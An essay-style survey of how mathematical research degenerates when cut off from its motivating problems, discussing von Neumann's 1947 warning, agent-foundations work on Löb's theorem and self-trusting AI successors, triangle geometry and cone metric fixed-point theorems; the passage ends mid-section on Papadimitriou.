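# Degeneration of mathematical research cut off from its motivating problems

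## What formal research is answerable to

A mathematical subject degenerates when it keeps producing correct results that matter less and less, either to other mathematics or to the question that started the work. John von Neumann used the word this way in a 1947 essay, where he warned that a mathematical subject far from its source in experience is in danger of degenerating. Critics have since brought a similar charge against formal theories of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Assessing such a charge requires knowing the work's motivating problem, which is the question outside mathematics that people started, funded or justified the work to help answer. A proof only has to follow the rules of logic, but a research effort that attracts money and talent because of a motivating problem also has to help answer it eventually.

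### Models, idealizations and theorems

To study gases, planets or computers mathematically, a researcher first builds a formal model, a set of exactly defined objects and rules that represent some part of the world. Philosophers of science call that part of the world the model's target system. Standard examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* include the billiard ball model of a gas and the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and their prey. Nearly every model contains idealizations, deliberate simplifications or distortions that make the problem tractable, such as a frictionless plane, a perfectly spherical planet or an economic agent who knows everything. A theorem is a statement proved from the model's definitions and assumptions. If the proof is correct, the theorem will always be true of the model, but no proof inside the model can show whether it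 is true of the target system.

Philosophers have tried to say when a conclusion about an idealized system applies to a real one. According to the encyclopedia, Ronald Laymon treats the ideal as the end point of a series of refinements, and requires that as a real system gets closer to the ideal, its behaviour gets closer to the ideal system's behaviour. Ice has only a little friction, so a frictionless model of motion on an ice rink is fairly accurate, and it would be more accurate on smoother ice. This condition fails at what physicists call a singular limit, where the ideal system behaves differently from the systems that approach it. The theory of phase transitions contains examples. A correct theorem can therefore be irrelevant. Its assumptions may remove the feature that decides the real case, or it may answer a slightly different question from the one people cared about.

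### Alignment and agent foundations

Alignment research covers present AI systems and future ones that may be more capable than the people overseeing them. Much of it is experimental. Agent foundations is a smaller, mathematical and philosophical branch that studies idealized reasoning and decision-making, including how an agent should form beliefs, choose among actions, or reason about other agents like itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, did much to start it. MIRI researcher Nate Soares (2016) gave the rationale in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. He thought that reliable abstract reasoning is a crucial part of alignment, and he doubted that people could secure it in an advanced system without a principled understanding of how such reasoning works. An argument of this kind needs a tie, meaning a stated chain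 of steps, each open to challenge, by which a formal result would bear on its motivating problem.

### One tie, worked through

The best-known example in agent foundations has four links.

1. The safety question: will an AI that builds a more capable successor, or rewrites itself into one, keep its goals?
2. The model: an agent that takes an action only when it can prove, in a fixed system of logic, that the action achieves its goal.
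3. The formal problem: can this agent trust proofs made by a successor that uses the same system?
4. The result: Löb's theorem rules out blanket trust, and a series of papers offers partial ways round it.

In the abstract included in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares observe that an agent able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. An agent therefore has to reason about a smarter successor in abstract terms, which they call the Vingean principle. Formal proof suits this because one can prove a general fact about everything a program will do without running it.

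Let S be the system of logic, containing at least Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers), and let Prov(A) be the arithmetical statement that S has a proof of A. The successor acts only on proofs in S, so the first agent knows, for any action the successor takes, that S proves "this action achieves the goal". To conclude that the action does achieve the goal, the first agent must also prove within S the principle Prov(A) → A, "if A is provable, then A is true".

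Löb's theorem determines when S can prove Prov(A) → A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts that Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about sentences that assert their own provability, and that M. Löb answered three years later by showing that Peano arithmetic proves Prov(A) → A only when it already proves A. To see why, suppose S proves Prov(A) → A. Gödel's technique of self-reference supplies a sentence B that S can prove equivalent to "if B is provable, then A". If S proves B, then S proves "if B is provable, then A". S also proves that B is provable, because checking a proof is mechanical, so S proves A. This argument is simple enough to carry out within S, so S proves "if B is provable, then A is provable". Together with the starting supposition, this lets S prove "if B is provable, then A", which is equivalent to B. So S proves B, and therefore proves A.

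If A is the falsehood 0 = 1, the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The theorem means that the agent can have the principle it needs only for statements it could prove anyway. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) says that a proof system cannot trust itself except when it "already knows the answer". That exception does not help here, because a more capable successor is meant to find answers that the first agent does not have.

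Nik Weaver (2013) describes a smaller case of this difficulty in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. A machine is allowed to perform some action once it has verified a sentence A. It builds an assistant that reasons in the same system, and the assistant reports a proof of A. The machine can conclude only that A is provable, so it must check the proof line by line, although it already knows the check will succeed. A programmer can fix this by letting the machine act on "A is provable" as well as on A. This does not solve the successor question, where the machine would have to approve, in advance and all at once, every judgement on which another agent will ever act.

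Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, set out the problem of agents that "tile", meaning their decision systems will approve the construction of highly similar agents, so that the pattern repeats. Each agent could be given a logic strong enough to prove its successor's logic sound, but the logic would then weaken with every generation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's two constructions each give an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next and none drops below a set level of deductive power.

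Weaver called the constructions clever but noted their "nonstandard flavor", which he thought was probably unavoidable and which his own solution shares. He replaces truth with a weaker notion, assertibility, and a system can consistently prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Each agent must prove that its action makes the goal assertible κ times over (assertible that it is assertible, and so on), with κ one lower for each successor. If there are infinitely many successors, one must be able to count down from κ by ones forever. No ordinary whole number allows this, but the theory is still consistent because some ordinary number satisfies any given finite set of its axioms.

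More recent work changes the agent. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens the logic of belief to little more than the requirement that agents not believe inconsistencies, which is too weak to prove Löb's theorem. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, drop proof as the basis for action and study agents that maximize expected utility, the probability-weighted average payoff.

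### How each link can fail

None of the objections below touches the truth of Löb's theorem.

Whether an AI will keep its goals through its successors may be the wrong safety question, or only part of the right one. Keeping them perfectly does not help if the goals were bad at the start, and Demski and colleagues suggest that people's justified trust in AI systems is perhaps even more important than an AI's trust in its successors. A reviewer who assessed MIRI's papers in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, raised a different doubt, that developers might build tools that are not agents at all. Soares replied that the distinction between agents and tools has little bearing on whether the research is useful, but he put off the argument for this to a later occasion.

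The model draws the most criticism. The same reviewer expected real agents to be heuristic reasoners that use logic where it helps, and doubted that the foundational problem had any relevance to them. Fallenstein and Soares had acknowledged, in the abstract that MIRI published, that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. Soares argued in defence that if heuristics approximate something that would not work, the approximation probably will not work either, and that the self-referential trick behind Löb's theorem is not limited to logic.

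This defence depends on Laymon's condition, and there is reason to think the condition fails. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. If that is right, the obstacle may vanish once an agent accepts high confidence in place of proof, and the proof-bound agent would be a singular limit, a poor guide even to agents that differ from it only slightly. Soares conceded much of this. He agreed with another reviewer that principled probabilistic reasoning would probably not run into analogous problems, pointed out that humans more or less manage to trust themselves, and said that the aim of the research was to turn such intuitions into formal theory. That aim is respectable, but it makes the theorem a clue about reasoning in general rather than a prediction of what will go wrong in a particular machine.

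Safety may not require blanket trust, so someone could accept the model and still reject the formal problem. A reviewer proposed letting agents build successors to some large finite depth, or letting them improve one module at a time. Soares answered that MIRI had tried the modular approach without success and that finite depth does not address the underlying problem. Weaver pointed out that a designer could allow the second agent only to prove theorems, or could restrict which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite.

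*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) goes further in this direction. It describes self-modifying programs in which a small trusted checker accepts a change only if it comes with a proof that it meets a stated policy. Amin demonstrates this with a tower of programming-language interpreters, each able to alter the one below. The checker accepts a change that lets a number act as a multiplication function and rejects one that would double every numerical result. Because no step relies on a proof the checker has not examined, Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. However, the property preserved is a modest one about how programs run, much weaker than a guarantee that a system keeps its goals.

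Lastly, the result may be too weak to help with the safety question. Demski and colleagues first prove that an agent that chooses its whole policy in one calculation never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. They found this unsatisfying because a single calculation leaves no second decision-maker to trust. Their next theorem covers an agent that decides case by case, but it assumes that the agent's separate choices already coordinate well, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". They go on to look for better assumptions, and they say that theorems of this kind have a long way to go before they yield significant practical advice.

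### Three kinds of distance

When critics complain that formal work has moved far from its problem, they can mean quite different things.

A theorem is distant in subject matter from its motivating problem to the extent that the two concern different objects. Löb's theorem is about arithmetic, so it is far from problems about AI successors, but it was not at all distant from Henkin's question, which it answered completely. This kind of distance is common in applied mathematics and does no harm as long as the theorem remains connected to the problem.

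A result's distance from its motivating problem can be counted in generations, meaning the number of papers between them, each taking its question from the one before. Later papers may barely mention the motivating problem. MIRI's "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" brought a form of self-trust into theorem-proving software, but a reviewer quoted by Soares found only brief allusions to its connection to safety and had to work out the connection from prior knowledge of MIRI's concerns. Later papers can still explain their motivation. *Understanding Trust*, by Demski and colleagues, appeared twelve years after the first tiling paper, and it begins with the safety purpose and lists four areas where the theorems might apply.

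A standard of success that has moved away from the original problem is harder to notice, because authors can keep the problem's vocabulary while they change what counts as doing well. "Inductive Coherence", a MIRI paper on assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, judged a predictor roughly by whether it eventually exploits every pattern of a certain kind. A reviewer objected that this measures strength more than safety, since a system that misses a pattern can be safe if it is suitably uncertain. Soares was frank that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. Such an intermediate standard is legitimate, but somebody has to check from time to time that meeting it helps answer the original question.

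### Degeneration and its neighbours

Error and difficulty are both more common than degeneration and can resemble it. An error is a false theorem or a broken proof, and a careful referee can find it. The proofs in a degenerating subject are correct, so checking them more carefully doesn't reveal the degeneration. A difficult problem can hold up a field for decades while the field stays connected to the questions that motivated it. Weaver, for example, thought the problem of delegated action, as originally posed, was unlikely to have a standard solution.

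Abstraction alone doesn't count against a subject either. If the Vingean principle is right, we can study trust in a smarter successor only abstractly, and a paper full of concrete detail about the successor would no longer be about that problem. Much pure mathematics has no practical use and was never meant to have any. It has no outside problem to drift from, so it degenerates only if it stops mattering to other mathematics. Whether or not a subject has an outside problem, one unused theorem proves little, because degeneration is a trend, and detecting it requires comparing the subject's later results with its earlier ones.

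## Von Neumann's warning, premise by premise

Explanations of why a subject begins to degenerate usually start from von Neumann's essay *The Mathematician* (1947), which he wrote for readers outside mathematics in a University of Chicago collection, *The Works of the Mind*. He apologized that he could not properly document his points without technical mathematics, and he expected that many other mathematicians would not wholly share his views. The passage on degeneration, which *Three questions about John von Neumann* (2023) describes as frequently quoted, is a single paragraph near the end, and it depends on the argument before it.

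Von Neumann argued, roughly, that mathematical ideas come from experience. Once a subject has its ideas, it is guided by aesthetic standards and loses the outside pressure that keeps physics on course. Far from its source, it tends to take the easiest path, splits into trivial branches, and becomes baroque in style. He thought only new empirical ideas could then restore it.

### Where the ideas come from

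Von Neumann's three examples are geometry, calculus and the dispute over the foundations of mathematics.

Von Neumann thinks geometry began as a natural science, much like theoretical physics today, and that Euclid's axioms never fully detached it from experience. His best evidence is the long argument over Euclid's fifth postulate, which says in effect that exactly one parallel to a given line runs through any point off that line. Mathematicians wanted to know whether it followed from the other postulates. Felix Klein showed that it does not, by redefining a few basic terms so that a piece of the ordinary plane became non-Euclidean. His solution was purely logical, but people had singled out this postulate for an empirical reason, since it alone involves the entire infinite plane, which nobody has experienced. Gauss suspected that the choice between geometries might be a matter for observation,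 and with general relativity it ultimately became a question for physics.

Kepler's early attempts at integration were about measuring the volume of kegs, and Newton invented his version of calculus essentially for mechanics. Nobody had a rigorous formulation for over 150 years after Newton, yet von Neumann ranks the mathematics of that period with the best ever done.

The foundations dispute began when Cantor's theory of infinite sets led to contradictions. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer concluded that mathematicians were using ideas such as "existence" in an objectionable way, and he built a stricter mathematics, intuitionism, in which the contradictions did not arise. Von Neumann estimated that half of modern mathematics was either invalid under intuitionism or needed very complicated repairs. David Hilbert hoped to rescue the classical system by proving, with methods that even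 intuitionists accept, that it could never produce a contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem convinced von Neumann that this plan was essentially hopeless. Most mathematicians kept the classical system anyway, because its results were elegant and useful and because it seemed at least as well founded as the existence of the electron. Von Neumann admits that his own views on absolute mathematical truth changed three times during the dispute.

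Of these examples, geometry and calculus support the premise best, because they show mathematics growing out of experience. The foundations dispute shows only that standards of rigour can change, and so that something besides abstract logic enters into mathematics. Von Neumann admits that he could not convince himself this extra ingredient must be empirical, since it might be philosophical. He also concedes that the empirical origins of abstract algebra, topology and set theory are untraceable or very remote. He concludes only that the empirical origin of mathematical ideas is a "relatively good approximation to truth".

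Half a century before von Neumann, Hilbert also traced the oldest problems in every branch of mathematics to experience. He did so in *Mathematical Problems* (1900), the lecture that set out his famous list of unsolved questions. But he thought that as a branch succeeds, mathematicians begin to pose new problems on their own, often with little outside influence. His examples included prime numbers and Galois's theory of equations. He also thought that new questions keep coming from the outside world, and that in answering them mathematicians often solve old problems of their own.

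To show that both sources are fertile, Hilbert compared two problems. The problem of three bodies, which asks how three masses move under their mutual gravitation, came from astronomy, and Poincaré's work on it gave astronomers methods they later used. Fermat's claim that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2 was, in Hilbert's phrase, "a free invention of pure reason". It looked unimportant, but Ernst Kummer's attempts to prove it led him to ideal numbers and to a law about how they factor, and a generalization of that law became central to number theory. So even if von Neumann is right about beginnings, the claim that a subject must keep going back to experience to stay healthy needs separate evidence.

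### Aesthetic standards and outside problems

Von Neumann compares mathematics with theoretical physics because he considers physics the empirical science closest to mathematics. Physicists also judge a finished theory largely by its elegance, meaning its power to bring many different phenomena under a simple scheme. In his account, the two fields differ in where their problems come from. Physicists usually get theirs from experiments. Michelson's experiment on the speed of light led to special relativity, and puzzling atomic spectra led to quantum mechanics. Physicists have to resolve such conflicts between theory and experiment. Mathematicians also recognize some problems as important, but each mathematician is free to leave them and work on something else.

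This freedom affects how a field is organized. According to von Neumann, most theoretical physicists at almost any time were working on one or two narrow topics, and a good physicist could still have a working knowledge of more than half of the subject. He doubted that any living mathematician had much of a relationship to more than a quarter of mathematics. With so much choice, mathematicians select problems mainly by taste. They like a problem that is easy to state, very hard to approach, and solved by a surprising twist. If a proof is long, they want a simple general principle that explains its complications. Von Neumann grants that this account is controversial and that he cannot prove it.

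The contrast with physics is less sharp than it first appears. General relativity, another of his examples, came from a clash between special relativity and Newton's theory of gravitation, with no experiment forcing the issue. Physicists had to resolve the clash because they could neither keep both theories nor abandon the problem. Physics is not inherently safe from this degeneration, either. *Theory Vision, LHCP 2016* (2016), a conference talk on particle physics, quotes the warning and says that it applies "even more forcefully to theoretical physics". If so, physicists are protected only as long as experiments keep giving them difficulties to resolve.

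Hermann Weyl, who had been Brouwer's chief ally in the foundations dispute, accepted this contrast between mathematicians and physicists. He told a Princeton conference, in an after-dinner address, that mathematicians are more likely than physicists to follow "the line of least resistance" because reality controls them less (Weyl 1946, *Hermann Weyl at the Princeton Bicentennial*). Von Neumann, who had chaired a session at the conference, used the same phrase in his essay, published the next year.

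### The line of least resistance

Von Neumann then compares the subject to a stream that, far from its source, separates into a multitude of insignificant branches, and says it becomes a disorganized mass of details. He doesn't say exactly why this happens, and his own account of mathematical taste makes it puzzling, because people who want a simple principle behind every complication ought to dislike such a mass. The most natural explanation is that degeneration begins when people stop choosing problems by taste and start choosing ones their existing methods can already solve.

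Weyl described one form of this, using George Pólya and Gábor Szegő's distinction between generalization by condensation, which is valuable, and generalization by dilution, which is easy but worth little. If someone generalizes a theorem while problems of recognized interest remain unsolved at its original level of generality, Weyl advised writing up the result and locking it in a drawer until it helps solve one of those problems. Dilution always gives people something to publish, because almost any theorem can be extended to cover more cases. Weyl remembered a flood of mediocre papers from the heyday of integral equations, though he counted the subject among the great mathematical events of his lifetime.

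Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics and science, also drew on the essay in *Proofs and Refutations*, first published in 1963–64. In this dialogue, a teacher and students discuss the conjecture that a polyhedron's vertices minus its edges plus its faces always equal 2. A cube satisfies it, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its inside gives 4, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains. One can save the formula by adding a correction for cavities, another for ring-shaped faces, and so on, so that each version is true of more solids than the last. A student called Rho objects that not every increase in content is an increase in depth, and here Lakatos quotes von Neumann on the danger of degeneration and the protection that exceptional taste can offer. The example illustrates von Neumann's fear well because every step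 is correct. Lakatos's better-known use of "degenerating", for scientific programmes that fail to predict new facts, is a different idea.

### When distance does no harm

Von Neumann thinks a mathematical subject far from experience can stay healthy if it is surrounded by related subjects that still have closer empirical connections, or if it is influenced by people with exceptionally well-developed taste.

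The first condition is plausible because neighbouring subjects can pose questions that a field would not have thought to ask, and can use its answers. Weyl's career offers an example. In 1910 a question about heat conduction led him to study how the fractional parts of the multiples of an irrational number spread out. He began working on this seriously three years later, after hearing that someone had applied the same fact to a problem in astronomy. His results then supplied a missing link in G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood's work on expressing whole numbers as sums of powers, a connection Weyl had not seen when he published them. Such exchanges would not help much, though, if all the neighbouring subjects were drifting too.

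Taste is harder to assess. Von Neumann requires that people with taste have influence, so a few whom everyone else ignores are not enough. Observers will also be tempted to infer good taste from good results. If a remote subject flourishes, someone can always say afterwards that it had good neighbouring subjects or tasteful leaders, and if it declines, that it lacked them. Unless someone judges the taste independently before the outcome is known, no case could count against the warning.

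Von Neumann also gives no examples of degeneration, so readers have to take his word that it happens. He says that it would be easy to trace the evolution of particular subjects "into the baroque and the very high baroque", but that this would be too technical for the occasion. He does not accuse algebra, topology or set theory of degenerating, and he says that two other abstract subjects, differential geometry and group theory, later proved very useful in physics.

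### The case for autonomy

Hardy's *A Mathematician's Apology* is the classic statement of the view that pure mathematics owes nothing to the outside world. As Weyl summarizes it, Hardy held that only dull mathematics is useful or harmful, and that the real mathematics of Gauss, Riemann and Ramanujan is neither. Weyl thought this division was false, since Riemann was as respectable a mathematician when he studied shock waves as when he studied the zeta function, which is central to the theory of prime numbers. Hardy's claim that mathematics need not be useful does not really answer von Neumann, who worried that mathematics cut off from experience would become bad mathematics.

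Armand Borel, a former member of Bourbaki, the collective of mostly French mathematicians whose textbooks became a symbol of abstraction, gave a more direct answer. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had proposed rules for keeping speculative mathematics apart from rigorous mathematics. Borel replied in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (Atiyah and colleagues, 1994) that the last thing mathematics needs is pundits who issue guidelines to the supposedly less enlightened. He pointed out that warnings about dangerous directions were nothing new. In the late 1940s Weyl had worried about the trend towards abstraction, with Bourbaki's books as a prime example. Around 1952, after a burst of achievement by French mathematicians, Weyl reportedly told a colleague, "I take it all back." Borel had this at second hand, so it is weak evidence about Weyl, but his claim about the period carries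 more weight. Borel wrote that over the next quarter of a century pure mathematicians solved one fundamental problem after another and unified separate areas, while some people continued to complain about the gap between pure mathematics and applications.

Borel's main example is topology, the study of the properties of shapes that survive stretching and bending. Von Neumann had described it as having few empirical connections. In the early 1950s algebraic methods dominated the subject. By about 1956 Borel himself felt that this had gone too far, and wished that some people would "get their hands dirty" with more intuitive, geometric approaches. Some soon did, and topology reached what he called a beautiful equilibrium between algebraic and geometric points of view. He insisted that this happened because gifted people followed their own inclinations, not because of any solemn warning.

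This is the best counterexample to von Neumann in the debate, although Borel had a stake in the question. A subject remote from experience became one-sided and then recovered without any new empirical ideas. The case fits two of von Neumann's other remarks quite well, since gifted people brought about the recovery and did so by returning to something more concrete. But the concrete things were shapes that mathematicians could imagine and draw without observing anything. Borel's conclusion is also milder than Hardy's. He welcomed exchange between mathematics and the sciences and defended only the freedom to do pure mathematics for those who want to. That freedom makes sense for people who have promised nothing but good mathematics, but it does not excuse work that is meant to address a motivating problem.

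### Recognizing the baroque in time

The danger signal is useful only if people can see it before a subject has declined. Von Neumann says that a subject's style is usually classical at the beginning and that trouble starts when it becomes baroque. This is doubtful as a description of how papers look. His own account of early calculus describes a development "as confused and ambiguous as can be". Weyl thought that the person who first breaks through typically does rough work and that others find the smooth proof later. Hilbert's theory of integral equations followed this pattern, and simpler arguments soon followed his own. Weyl even thought that clumsiness could be an advantage. When he and a student extended the theory of group representations from finite to continuous groups, they started from an ingenious but awkward paper of 1893, and he believed that more polished later work might have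 made the task harder.

"Classical" makes better sense as a description of ideas. A classical subject would then have a few strong ideas that explain most of its results, however untidy the proofs, while a baroque one would have many results with no simple idea behind them. This reading fits von Neumann's remark that a long proof should have a simple principle behind it, but it makes a subject harder to judge, because a unifying idea may not have been found yet. Hilbert thought it difficult and often impossible to judge the value of a problem in advance, and a reasonable observer could have badly misjudged the value of Fermat's problem.

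Some evidence about a subject's health is available before we know how it turns out. Hilbert said that every real advance in mathematics brings sharper tools and simpler methods, which help people understand earlier theories and discard older, more complicated developments. This suggests comparing a subject at two dates. If newer methods have replaced older ones, the subject is probably healthy, but there is reason to worry if methods have only accumulated, so that newcomers must learn more and more before they can do anything. Weyl's drawer gives a similar test: whether a generalization has yet helped solve a problem people cared about before it existed. Neither test can rule out that the unifying idea will still arrive.

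Even very good judges can misread signs of decline. In 1931 Weyl said that the mathematical substance available for abstraction was nearly exhausted, and predicted that the next generation would have a hard time. In 1946 he still thought this challenge had been only partly met. If Borel is right about the decades that followed, Weyl was too pessimistic. Von Neumann makes the weaker claim that a baroque style signals danger. Such a style is a good reason to look closely at a subject, and perhaps to move some effort elsewhere, but not to declare the subject finished.

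### Experience, or only a problem from outside

Once a subject has become baroque, von Neumann writes, "the only remedy seems to me to be the rejuvenating return to the source", by which he means bringing in ideas that are "more or less directly empirical". He is convinced that mathematics has needed such returns to stay fresh and will need them in future. He does not describe any subject that became baroque and then recovered in this way. *Three questions about John von Neumann* treats the passage as describing a path that mathematicians might choose, and that he chose himself, but he seems to have intended a stronger claim.

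In von Neumann's comparison with physics, experience gives researchers problems that they did not pick for their own convenience and a standard of success that they cannot adjust. A problem from elsewhere in mathematics can do both. Fermat's did so for Kummer, and the unsolved problems in Weyl's drawer test are meant to do so for everyone. Hilbert thought that people who look for methods without a definite problem in mind mostly look in vain, but he did not require the problem to be empirical. He compared mathematics to an organism whose vitality depends on the connection of its parts, and he expected theories to reveal unsuspected relations to one another as they developed. This is nearly the opposite of von Neumann's image of a stream dividing into separate branches. Topology and number theory suggest that pure mathematics can renew itself in Hilbert's way, at least some of the time.

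In Lakatos's philosophy, counterexamples partly substitute for experience, protecting mathematics from error but not from triviality. According to Shaffer's *Lakatos' Quasi-empiricism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2015), Lakatos thought that mathematics is "quasi-empirical". As in the sciences, a false consequence can overturn the assumptions behind it, though the refuting cases in mathematics are imagined objects, such as the hollow cube, rather than observations. But a counterexample only shows that a conjecture is false, and mathematicians can answer it with yet another correction term.

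A problem from outside gives research a direction, but it does not guarantee that the work is worth doing. The Russian mathematician Igor Shafarevich asked whether mathematics without a purpose becomes what Hegel called an "idiotic infinity", an endless continuation that leads nowhere. In the passage reprinted in *Remembering Igor R. Shafarevich* (2025), he considers practical applications as a source of purpose, but observes that a mathematician may then find his purpose in filling a state's orders, by computing a rocket's trajectory or designing a listening device.

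Weyl's safeguard was reflection. He said that mathematicians need both to construct things and to think about what their constructions mean, and that construction without reflection is in danger of losing its way. He also welcomed broader contact with reality, but a researcher can reflect at any time, without waiting for an experiment. Reflection would catch many of the failures von Neumann describes, because a person who regularly asks what a generalization is for will produce fewer pointless ones.

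Weyl's own work, however, shows the limit of reflection. In his attempt at a unified theory of gravitation and electromagnetism, he introduced the principle of gauge invariance, which physicists still use. He correctly related the principle to the conservation of electric charge, but he thought it linked electromagnetism with gravitation, when in fact it links electromagnetism with the wave description of the electron. Weyl did not think he could have discovered this by reflecting harder, because it could come to light only after quantum theory existed. When the motivating problem concerns the world, people can work on a model for years with a clear outside question in mind and still have tied it to the wrong thing. Von Neumann's demand for empirical ideas is therefore easier to defend for this kind of work than for the pure mathematics he was writing about.

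## How degeneration shows in a field of mathematics

Von Neumann gave no examples of degeneration, but triangle geometry and the theory of fixed points in "cone metric spaces" can serve as examples. Both are simple enough for an outsider to see how a field can accumulate correct results that don't matter much. Invariant theory, a much larger subject, looked just as exhausted around 1900 but later became important again, so it is a good test of any list of warning signs.

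### Triangle geometry

School geometry includes a few special points of a triangle. The medians, which join each corner to the midpoint of the opposite side, meet at the centroid, and the lines that bisect the angles meet at the incentre. In 1873 the French civil engineer Émile Lemoine published a paper on another such point, where the three medians meet after each is reflected in the line that bisects its angle. Other geometers found more points, lines and circles. By the end of the century, French textbooks had a chapter on the "new geometry of the triangle", as Romera-Lebret (2014) describes in *La nouvelle géométrie du triangle à la fin du XIXe siècle*.

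In an 1892 book, in a passage that Romera-Lebret reprints, the Jesuit Auguste Poulain wrote that the points and lines already named had produced many theorems. If geometers defined and named far more of them, he reasoned, the number of statements they could easily formulate would presumably become immense. He was right, because new points are easy to define. For example, a geometer can put weights at a triangle's three corners and find the balance point. Equal weights give the centroid, weights proportional to the lengths a, b and c of the opposite sides give the incentre, and weights proportional to a², b² and c² give Lemoine's point. The geometer can also use a³, b³ and c³, or any other power, and ask which lines and circles each new point lies on. The resulting theorems are true, but few of them would help anyone who was not already studying triangles.

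According to Clark Kimberling's web page *Triangle Geometers*, the wave of publications in triangle geometry collapsed in the early twentieth century. In his 1940 history of mathematics, Eric Temple Bell wrote that geometers had long since moved the subject's treasures to a museum. The mathematician Philip J. Davis, in a short history of the field published in 1995, suggested that it declined because its methods were exhausted, it had few connections to other fields, and its deeper results were visually too complicated. He also suggested that professionals regarded it as elementary and that their tastes had shifted from pictures to algebra.

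Exhausted methods and missing connections are evidence of degeneration, but low status is not, because a subject can go out of fashion while it still has good problems. Whiteley (1999) gives an example from discrete geometry, the wider field to which he assigns triangle geometry. In the 1970s, mathematicians compiled 28 sets of new problems for a symposium on Hilbert's list, and none covered discrete geometry. Yet one of Hilbert's own questions in that field, whether the usual way of stacking oranges is the densest, stayed open until 1998. Some mathematicians were openly hostile. According to the University of Toronto Magazine, the French mathematician Jean Dieudonné shouted "Death to triangles!" at an education conference in 1959, though research on triangles had by then been quiet for decades.

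Computers have since revived the subject. In 1994 Kimberling introduced a general definition of a triangle centre, roughly any point whose position is given by a suitably symmetrical formula in the side lengths. His online encyclopedia now has more than 70,000 entries. The definition is better evidence of recovery than the number of entries, because it unites many separate discoveries under one idea, while Poulain's method could always supply more entries.

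### A generalization worked through

Triangle geometers kept finding new objects, but many of the theorems presented as new in the more recent literature on cone metric spaces were old theorems in different notation.

A fixed point of a map T is a point x with T(x) = x. Stefan Banach's contraction theorem of 1922 applies to a complete metric space, which is a set with a numerical distance ρ between any two points and no gaps where a limit ought to be. If there is a constant k less than 1 such that ρ(Tx, Ty) ≤ k ρ(x, y) for all x and y, then T has exactly one fixed point, and applying T repeatedly from any starting point gives a sequence that converges to it. The theorem is useful because one can often rewrite an equation, classically a differential equation, so that its solution is a fixed point.

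In 2007 L. G. Huang and X. Zhang proved fixed-point theorems for spaces in which the distance between two points is a vector. To compare vectors, one chooses a cone P, a set of vectors that count as positive, and writes u ≤ v when v − u belongs to P. In the plane, P could contain every vector whose two components are both zero or more. Then u ≤ v means that neither component of u is larger than the matching component of v. The contraction condition looks the same as Banach's, with d as the vector distance:

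d(Tx, Ty) ≤ k d(x, y).

Du (2010), in *A note on cone metric fixed point theory and its equivalence*, showed how to turn such a distance back into a number by composing it with a scalar function. Choose a vector e in the interior of the cone and let

ρ(x, y) = the smallest number r for which d(x, y) ≤ r e.

Such an r always exists because every vector is less than some multiple of e. The function ρ is an ordinary distance. It is symmetric because d is, and it satisfies the triangle inequality because if d(x, y) ≤ r e and d(y, z) ≤ s e, then d(x, z) ≤ (r + s) e. If ρ(x, y) = 0, then d(x, y) ≤ 0, and since d is never negative, d(x, y) = 0 and x = y.

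If T satisfies the vector condition, then d(x, y) ≤ r e implies d(Tx, Ty) ≤ k d(x, y) ≤ k r e, so ρ(Tx, Ty) ≤ k ρ(x, y). This is Banach's condition. Completeness also carries over, so his 1922 theorem already gives the fixed point.

In the plane with e = (1, 1), ρ is the larger of the two components. A standard example of a cone metric on the real line is d(x, y) = (|x − y|, α|x − y|), where α is a fixed nonnegative number. Both components are multiples of the usual distance, and ρ is the usual distance multiplied by the larger of 1 and α.

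Karapınar and Abdeljawad (2011), in *A Gap in the Paper "A Note on Cone Metric…"*, found a gap in one of Du's theorems and repaired it in two pages. Khamsi (2010), in *Remarks on cone metric spaces and fixed point theorems of contractive mappings*, concluded that most of the new results "are merely copies of the classical ones". There are exceptions, because the conversion to ordinary metric spaces needs a cone with an interior, and some fixed-point theorems with more complicated conditions do not follow from it directly.

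Such generalizations are easy to produce because the proof of Banach's theorem uses few properties of numbers. It only adds distances, multiplies them by k and compares them, which also works with vectors and a cone. An author can take a known proof, replace the numbers with vectors, and check each line. The next author can change the contraction condition, or start from a b-metric, a kind of distance for which the triangle inequality holds only up to a constant factor. Du and Karapınar (2013), in *A note on cone b-metric and its related results*, asked whether fixed-point results for cone b-metrics generalized the existing ones or were equivalent to them. The calculation above also works for cone b-metrics if one keeps track of the constant.

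In the plane, the vector version gives no finer estimate of error than Banach's theorem. After n steps the remaining distance to the fixed point is at most kⁿ/(1 − k) times the first step. With a vector distance this bounds every component separately, whereas ρ bounds only the largest. But each component satisfies the contraction condition by itself, so Banach's estimate gives the separate bounds as well. Some papers also offer applications, and Guo's *A generalization of Banach's contraction principle for some non-obviously contractive operators* includes one to differential equations. Such an application shows the value of the generalization only if the ordinary theorem could not have given the same result.

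### Papadimitriou's network

A referee reading only one of these papers might find little wrong with it, because the proofs are correct and the question usually comes from a recent paper. In *Database Metatheory*, the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou (1995) suggested why such trouble is hard to notice from inside a field. He wondered what could cause a crisis in an applied science such as database research, where there are no observations of nature to contradict a theory.

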